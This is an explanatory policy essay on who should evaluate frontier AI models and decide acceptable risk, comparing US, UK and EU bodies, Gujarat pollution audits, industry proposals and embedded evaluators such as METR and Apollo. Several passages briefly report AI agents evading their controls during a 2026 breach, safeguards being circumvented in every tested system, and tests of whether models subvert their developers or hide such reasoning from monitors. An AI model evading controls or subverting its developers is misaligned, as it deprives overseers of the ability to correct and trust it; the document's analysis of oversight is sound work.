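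The force's latest output came from a meeting on 3 December with the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a weaker commitment on board oversight: each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the same date in January. These deadlines are useful, and they suggest that Clayton is using his knowledge of corporate oversight, but none requires the government to test a model itself. The force's initial 120-day term ends in mid-February, soon after the last deadline.

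### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's equivalent of the US centre, the UK AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million a year. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues reported that the institute had dozens of researchers, including some of the best in the field, and it has since said it has more than 100 technical staff.

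The UK AI Security Institute has hired openly from AI companies. Its early leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. A large team makes such hiring less risky, because people from different companies can check each other's work and the institute can assign a model to testers with no connection to its developer.

The institute has also published results awkward for the industry. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published their tests of an Anthropic model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and found that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried. A body eager to please the companies would probably not have published that finding.

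But the institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. A company that disliked its findings could refuse the next test, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. Araujo and colleagues describe a concern that this dependence weakens oversight and that voluntary testing makes politicians less inclined to regulate.

The institute is part of a government department, so ministers can redirect it. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. There is no evidence that this agreement influenced any of the institute's tests, but a government that wants a company's help has a reason not to embarrass it.

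### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office was set up as a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

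These powers make the office less dependent on companies' goodwill, because a company that refuses access risks a fine. But the office still needs experts who can understand what it obtains. When the office opened in 2024, the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people there, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists, and the office's duties extend well beyond the most advanced models. It also competes with the companies and the British institute for the same small group of specialists.

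The Act partly addresses the hiring problem. It provides for a scientific panel of outside experts, so the office can use specialists who would not become full-time officials. Panel members must be independent of the companies and can alert the office to a dangerous model. Like Kapoor's fellow academics, many of them will have little experience of unreleased models, but the office can now use its powers to get them access.

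The Hugging Face breach happened about three weeks before the enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident. California also has a mandatory reporting law, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold. Legal duties can therefore fail to cover a serious event if legislators define such events badly or leave investigation to a regulator's discretion.

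The European AI Office is somewhat independent of any one national government, but not of politics. Its decisions are those of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies are based. The Commission might avoid imposing a large fine for reasons unrelated to safety. Enforcement began only four months ago, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission will do this.

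### Five tests

| | US testing centre | Super Intelligence Force | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical, but with a small budget and no permanent head | Law, government and investment | Strong and technical | Mixed, with an outside scientific panel |
| Access to models | By agreement | None of its own | By agreement | A legal right |
| Independence from industry | Limited by its need for access | Limited by members' and advisers' ties to investors | Limited by its need for access | Stronger, because access does not depend on goodwill |
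| Independence from politicians | Weak and falling | None, by design | Limited, as part of a ministry | Limited, as part of the Commission |
| Power to act | None | Only through members' agencies | None | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal |

The British institute has the most expertise and the European office the most power. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages both in separating testing from regulation and in combining them. Companies may cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them, but an agency that does both can write rules that make more technical sense. The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for a legal right of access, since a company has little commercial reason to volunteer an internal prototype for testing.

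All four bodies are only weakly independent of politicians, a problem that gets less attention than regulatory capture by industry. In three years, the US centre changed from a safety institute into a body named after the president's preferred term, and it lost a director, reportedly because of where he had previously worked. A fixed term for its head would help, but perhaps not much. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have fixed terms, but Trump still dismissed one in June 2025.

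A duty to publish might offer better protection. The law could require the centre to release a summary of every test within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A president could still replace the director but would find it harder to hide a finding. Congress could see that a report was missing without waiting for former officials to speak to a journalist.

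## Who should choose and pay the outside evaluators?

Publishing every test result would help the public only if the testers had no reason to go easy on the company. AI companies now choose most of their outside evaluators, much as plants in other industries choose their own auditors. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from textile mills and dye works in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

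A 1996 court order requires many of the more polluting plants in the state of Gujarat to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, for about a day each, measures what leaves the pipes and chimneys, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certifies auditors and, on paper, can strike off any who file inaccurate reports and close plants that break the limits.

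But the plant picks the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, and that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A thorough audit cost the auditor 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took the samples. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because accurate reports weren't profitable.

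The economists worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants in the existing system and changed three things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. In the second year the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500, depending on how accurate the auditor had been.
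- Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the visits, usually within about a week.

The re-checks showed how much the ordinary auditors had been hiding. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). When independent staff measured the same group of plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and most were higher. Under the reformed system, auditors put 39% of readings just below the limit, against 14% in the re-checks. The gap between the auditors' figure and the re-checked figure therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 25, a large improvement, though some auditors evidently kept understating pollution.

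Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their waste water contained half as much organic pollution as that of the other plants (roughly 150 milligrams per litre against 300). Their average particle levels fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, about halfway to the legal limit of 150.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made all three at once. They also paid more than the market rate, and the auditors had volunteered. Still, random assignment of plants makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose different auditors for their own reasons.

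A second part of the study suggests that inspection alone may not reduce pollution. Government teams increased their visits to a random half of a larger group of plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent these plants more than twice as many citations but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution. They suggest that a citation was too many steps away from a real penalty to change what a plant did.

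### Why appointment matters more than it seems

A simple model shows why an honest evaluator might shade a report. Let V be the future profit that an evaluator would lose by angering a client, r the chance that somebody re-checks the report, and P the cost to the evaluator of being caught. If every re-check exposes a false report, shading pays when:

V > r × P

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $6 million in profit from an AI company over the next three years. An outsider re-checks one report in five, and an evaluator caught shading a report in the company's favor loses $10 million in penalties and other business. The expected cost of a false report is then $2 million (0.2 × $10 million), much less than the $6 million the evaluator could lose by reporting honestly. The outsider would have to re-check more than 60% of reports to deter false ones.

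If someone other than the client chooses the next evaluator, the $6 million no longer depends on the report's findings, so the existing re-checks are enough. Duflo and colleagues similarly point out that random assignment makes it cheaper to reward accuracy.

Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. The economists recommended that the regulator fund a permanent version of the scheme by charging the plants. Plants would still pay, but they could not withhold a fee from an auditor whose findings they disliked.

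Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors and a legal limit for each pollutant, conditions that don't carry over to AI. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and they specialise, so a random draw might send experts in biological weapons to examine a company's internal monitoring. Re-checking might be easier in AI, because a company can preserve a model and its logs for a second team to repeat the test, whereas waste water flows away.

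### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, published the most detailed industry plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. It proposed a US standards body that would test the most capable models under federal oversight. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of developers who publish their models openly. TechCentral reported that independent experts would hold a majority.

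The body would set benchmarks to decide which models it covered. At first, companies would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

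He expects the companies to provide most of the money, because the body would need to attract world-class specialists and pay for large amounts of computing. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees pay for most of its work. FINRA writes rules, sends its own examiners into firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry.

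The SEC, a public financial regulator, supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The arrangement resembles the reformed Gujarat system in that a brokerage firm helps pay for its examiner but can't choose it.

A Lawfare article presents such federally supervised bodies as a ready-made solution for AI, because financial regulators have refined them for nearly a century. It argues that AI risk is a collective action problem, in which companies need a way to hold one another to rules that none would follow alone.

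Investor advocates think FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it, and object that, as a private body, it does not have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests. A 2009 review found that FINRA had missed warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, although the SEC had also failed to act on warnings. Some brokers complain instead that a private organisation has too much power over them. In 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed, ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

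The first stage of Hassabis's plan would be weaker than FINRA, because no company would have to submit a model or obey a finding. The later stage would be more like FINRA, but the federal AI testing centre lacks the kind of staff that lets the SEC supervise FINRA. The standards body would have most of the experts and money, so the centre could end up learning from the body it is meant to supervise.

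### A public agency, or evaluators it licenses

Dario Amodei had made a different proposal the month before in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models that used more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of these four risks, and with protections against political favouritism.

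According to TechCentral, Amodei agrees with Hassabis on the direction but not the design. They differ mainly on who would have the authority to stop a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman agreed on much else, including testing by outsiders before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models.

Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing. The government would license and inspect the private ones, an approach known as regulatory markets. In his outline, he does not specify whether developers could choose among the licensed evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat were licensed, but many still reported what their clients wanted. Licensing might not prevent this in AI either if companies could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

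State laws have so far concentrated on disclosure. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, that were meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California's law also requires large developers to state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Readers can learn from this that an evaluator was involved, but not whether the evaluator felt free to criticise.

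A federal law might override these state rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. He also relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that it seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. If Calvin is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with the strong public power that Amodei called for in June.

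### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies could do this without waiting for a law. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The case for embedding evaluators is that many dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which involved an internal prototype. It also would not reveal whether a company's monitors cover every system or whether staff respond properly to an alert. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits from demand for this work, but OpenAI's account of the breach supports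 its argument.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving six people from the nonprofit METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

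Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, which is part of Accenture, has also agreed to work with Anthropic. Anthropic says it is discussing similar arrangements with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

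Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets much of this standard. Donors fund it and it accepts no payment for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it relies on this for evaluation, research and engineering. For METR, V in the model above is the access its work requires rather than money. A company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back.

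A report from November offers some evidence on how freely METR can speak. In a separate project that began before the embedding scheme, its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. They estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published the report even though the timing must have been inconvenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. However, Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could convey its more detailed estimates.

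OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only what each assessment requires. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four of OpenAI's claims. One is that its training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and another is that monitors would detect any reasoning behind such behaviour.

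Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule could matter a great deal because the most damaging facts in the Hugging Face case concerned what staff knew and when.

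Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, since those commitments were weaker than Altman's promise.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

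METR's team differs from bank examiners on the points that the Gujarat experiment tested. In the United States, a public supervisor chooses a bank's examiners. The bank pays fees to the supervisor but can't dismiss an examiner or end the inspections. If an examiner finds a serious problem, the supervisor can order the bank to fix it, impose a fine or restrict its business. METR's team can publish a warning, but only Anthropic can act on it.

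One advantage METR has over bank supervisors is that it can publish findings. Bank supervisors keep most examination findings confidential, partly to avoid panicking depositors, so outsiders rarely learn of a warning in time to press for action. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Publishing those findings would have put more pressure on the supervisors, though it might also have started the run on the bank sooner.

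The size of the evaluation team also matters. Jacob Krell, a director at a security firm, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell offers no measurements, but the scale of OpenAI's search of its own records for past incidents suggests how much a small team would have to leave unread.

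| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator may see | Publication | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | The plant | The plant | Emissions on three visits a year | Report goes to the plant and regulator | The regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Random assignment | A central fund | The same | The same | The regulator |
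| Hassabis's standards body | The body | Mostly the industry, through the body | Models up to 30 days before release | Not settled | Nobody at first; later, a failed model could not enter the US market |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | The agency, or not settled if private evaluators do the work | Not settled | Enough to test for four risks | Not settled | The government, by blocking or reversing a release |
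| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; AI companies supply free use of models | Nearly what internal risk staff see | Yes, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| White House accord, as OpenAI applies it | OpenAI | By agreement; METR takes no fee | What each assessment requires | Apollo will publish, with redactions and limits on staff interviews | OpenAI |
| US bank examiners | A public supervisor | Banks, through fees to the supervisor | Most of the bank's records | Usually confidential | The supervisor |

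### Objections to oversight that the industry designs

Gabriela Ramos, who led work on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, objects to both Hassabis's and Amodei's plans. She thinks Hassabis's plan would give the companies too much influence over how the standards body is run, financed and organised. She asks how companies would select embedded evaluators, and suspects that Amodei's September proposals may be an attempt to forestall regulation. She also warns that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to restrict what they develop.

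Her objection to industry control is stronger than her objection to industry money. The Gujarat economists recommended charging the plants, and bank supervisors charge the banks. Industry funding becomes dangerous when those who pay can also pick the examiner, set the test or cut the budget after an unwelcome result. Hassabis's independent majority would help, though much depends on who appoints the independent members and whether they have recently worked for a developer.

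Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that standards need enforcement. He thinks the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking worked because countries or banks that ignored them faced real penalties. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," TechCentral quotes him as saying. He adds that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act.

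The Gujarat results support Wheeler up to a point. Better audits reduced pollution under a regulator that could close a plant, but extra inspections that led to few extra penalties had no clear effect. Nobody has run the same experiment where the only consequence of a bad report is embarrassment. Publishing the findings may put more pressure on an AI company that depends on public trust than on a textile mill, but it will put less pressure on the company when the finding is technical and customers like the product.

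Supporters of the industry plans answer that a government would struggle to do the job at all. Their case has three parts:

- A public agency has to persuade legislators to fund it, whereas the companies could pay for far more testing.
- A private body could match industry salaries, as the nuclear industry's inspectorate does.
- Congress may take years to pass a law. Hassabis would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, and Amodei notes that AI can change beyond recognition in the time legislators need to act.

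The point about speed is the strongest. Agreements with METR and Apollo were in place within about two months of Amodei's September essay, and no government could have created an agency, staffed it and given it access in that time. The other two points support only charging the companies and paying examiners well, and a government could do both by law. Financial regulators show that a fee on an industry can support a large professional staff. Ramos proposes using any pause in development to build such public expertise.

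A public body also carries risks. Anthropic said that no rules or protocol governed its negotiations with the government in June, when export controls kept two of its models offline for about two weeks. TechCentral suggests that a published test would make such decisions more predictable, but notes that Hassabis's plan would not change the government's export powers. A standards body could therefore clear a model, and ministers or a president could still block it for other reasons.

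An American body might also have little authority abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* suggests that Chinese developers are unlikely to heed one, since the only incentive is access to the US market. A developer that publishes its model openly can't recall it after a failed test. This weakens every national scheme, including a purely governmental one.

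### What had been set up by December 2026

The embedded evaluators have started work, but on terms set by the companies. Six METR staff are at Anthropic, and OpenAI has begun the first phase of its scheme with the four chosen organisations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. So far, none of these agreements is known to give an evaluator the power to delay a training run or release.

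The White House accord of 29 September extends outside checks, at least on paper, to all six signatories, which are due to hire auditors or evaluators by the end of the year. But each company chooses its own, so it could meet the deadline by hiring a strict evaluator with wide access or a friendly one with very little.

Hassabis wanted his standards body running by the end of 2026, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the idea within a day. After Amodei's September essay, Ramos wrote that Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to work on wider questions about AI, and that he and his team were still developing the body. The body's compulsory stage would need government backing. Congress has not created the agency Amodei asked for in June, and no American official has the power to assign an evaluator to an AI company or to order a second team to re-check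 the evaluator's work.

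## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even an evaluator with full access and nothing to gain can only estimate how likely a model is to cause harm. Somebody then has to decide whether that likelihood is low enough, and people who accept the same estimate can reasonably disagree about it.

### The same evidence, two decisions

Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one brings a loss L, and holding the model back brings neither. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, release is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Rearranged, that is:

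p < B / (B + L)

If the evaluators estimate p at 5%, someone who thinks the loss would be 9 times the benefit would release the model, because their threshold is 10%. Someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times the benefit would not, because their threshold is 1%. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about how to compare deaths with cures, or a permanent loss with a temporary gain, and an engineer has no special authority on those questions. Better testing would end their disagreement over the release only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%.

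Self-interest can look like a difference in values. If a company collected the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of a loss 99 times as large, it would accept a risk of up to about 9% (1/10.9). It would release the model at a 5% risk even if its executives agreed with the more cautious person about L.

The threshold also depends on the alternative to release. Suppose six more months of work would make the model safe but lose a tenth of the benefit. Releasing now then beats waiting only if p is below 0.1 × B/(B + L), which is 1% for the person whose threshold was 10%. If p is 5%, both people would now wait, so comparing release only with never releasing makes releasing now look better than it is.

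### Value judgements inside the evidence

One obvious way to divide the work is for experts to report p and leave B and L to everyone else. The philosopher Ernan McMullin defended a similar division for science in general, in which scientists judge a theory on the evidence and the people who apply it consider the consequences of its being wrong. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this division doesn't work, because scientists have to weigh the consequences of errors long before they report a result.

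Douglas's argument builds on what Carl Hempel called inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist needs a rule for how much evidence is enough, and a sensible rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Her example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without exposure, so researchers must choose how big a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error.

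AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose they watch an agent carry out 1,000 tasks. In 20 it clearly exceeds its instructions, and in another 40 the record is ambiguous. Counting only the clear cases gives a rate of 2%, while counting all 60 gives 6%. If the company holds back any model above 5%, the evaluators' decision about whether to count the ambiguous cases determines whether this model is held back.

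They should publish both figures, but a long evaluation may involve hundreds of such choices, and readers can't weigh the ones they never hear about. This was a large part of Douglas's answer to McMullin. She also thought that scientists, like anyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes, especially since the public treats what they say as authoritative.

Douglas argues that values help determine how much evidence to demand, but they cannot replace evidence. Wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. On her view, the estimate of p that reaches a decision-maker already reflects somebody's judgment about which errors matter.

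*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends Douglas's argument to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. If a law applied only to AGI, whoever wrote the definition would decide which abilities were dangerous enough to regulate.

### Where the threshold might go

Some writers have tried to derive a threshold from general principles. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be for us to safely ignore it. This fits the formula, in which a larger L lowers the threshold. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that might wipe out humanity. Under the formula, that threshold implies a loss about 10 million times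 the benefit.

Price considers the objection that anybody could use this principle to block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for now, though it offers no rule for cases where the estimates are tiny. More seriously, nobody can measure a one-in-10-million chance of disaster for an AI model. Price recalls that before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. His principle is more convincing as a reason to investigate a risk than as a rule for when to release a model.

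*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a practical case for setting a numerical limit on risk before estimating it. Otherwise, a company that sees an estimate of 5% could set its limit at 6%. The paper concedes that risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable, that a fixed limit tempts companies to estimate low, and that choosing a limit involves hard value judgements. It therefore recommends that thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping to set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

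In other industries, public bodies have set thresholds for acceptable risk. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Khlaaf and West find no socially accepted equivalent for AI, and think that the idea of an arms race has taken its place. They draw on the engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that risk analysis must include interpreting the public's attitudes and values.

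### How far the experts disagree

Experts disagree about p, so the public argument can't concentrate on B and L. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Under almost any plausible view of the benefits and losses, Yampolskiy would refuse to build such a system and LeCun would be willing to.

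Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 (10%) replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
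| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters, one from people who saw AI as a tool its owners can control and the other from people who expected it to become an agent its owners can't control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn these concepts, so the correlation doesn't show that learning them changes anyone's mind.

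The averages for safety researchers are unreliable because only about ten people, or 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. The survey predates the breaches of 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports that one leader at an AI company became substantially more worried about losing control after the Hugging Face incident. That is one person's remark at a conference, but it suggests a new survey might find different answers on the off switch.

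Experts are still useful even when they disagree this widely. Nearly everyone in Field's survey had an informed opinion about how models work, and about three quarters thought their colleagues should worry about catastrophe. But whoever appoints an expert panel can largely choose its conclusion by choosing its members. A panel of the safety researchers in Field's survey would reject the claim that people can always turn AI off, while a panel of the academics would split on it.

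The rule for combining experts' opinions can decide whether a model is approved. Suppose nine experts put the chance of disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 60%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.9%, so a panel with a 5% threshold would approve the model if it used the median and block it if it used the mean. The mean gives more weight to a lone warning, so choosing it involves a judgement about whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one. Experts can explain the consequences of that choice, but they have no more right than other people to make it.

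### The make-up of the AI safety field

Some critics think AI safety specialists represent the public especially poorly. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) merged into one community. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions, research and large sums of money sustain it, and its members have moved into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues worry that the community's moral convictions and factual claims support each other so closely that outsiders struggle to assess either. Their study examines the community's institutions and practices, so it can't show how many safety researchers share the same moral views.

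Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, July 2023) that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of AI. Part of their argument is the safety engineers' complaint about method. The question in their title goes beyond method, because whoever decides which harms count as safety problems also decides what goes into L.

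This distrust had political effects. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that for a long time the American left regarded safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She thinks that changed in 2026, when worry about rogue agents combined with public anger over data centres.

Defenders of the field reply that a narrow group can still be right. Responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk fearmongering, Price notes that the people warning of catastrophe include leading scientists such as Stuart Russell. He considers attacks on their motives irrelevant unless they bear on the credibility of the warning. He also rejects the choice between present and future harms, since the same institutions will have to handle both. In 2026, agents evaded their controls, as safety researchers had warned they might, which strengthens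 the first reply.

These replies work better for p than for L. A longtermist who counts future generations might set L a thousand times higher than someone who counts only people now alive, which would lower a threshold of 1% to about 0.001%. Neither choice is a factual mistake. But a group whose members mostly agree on whether to count future generations shouldn't set the threshold for people who may disagree, however good its forecasts are.

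### Sam Altman's trade-off

AI executives are an even narrower group. One of them, Sam Altman, told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things". He would not trade AI's benefits, or people's freedom to use it, for a promise of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI, an exception that many of his critics left out.

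Describing a disagreement with Anthropic, Altman said he understood the idea that one company should hold a very dangerous technology and hand out its benefits, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but Anthropic's actual proposals involve outside evaluators and a public regulator.

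Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* collected replies to Altman's claim that people have to accept some bad things from AI. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said Altman should not be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant. Pritzker's objection is more important. Altman's principle is hard to reject, because every society accepts some harm from cars and medicines, and a policy of allowing no scams would mean banning the telephone. But Altman didn't say how much harm would be too much, or how he would compensate the people harmed.

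Altman's exception doesn't settle much either. The Hugging Face breach was a hack, which he might regard as tolerable, but it was also a loss of control over agents for several days, which might count as catastrophic on a larger scale. Somebody has to decide which risks are tolerable and which are catastrophic, and OpenAI currently decides this for its own models.

### What the polls show

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice and argues that most people would refuse it. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

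The Quinnipiac result is the stronger of the two because the question included a downside. The pause question combines AI development with data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons. None of these figures shows that Americans reject Altman's bargain, because a person can want independent standards and still accept some scams and hacks.

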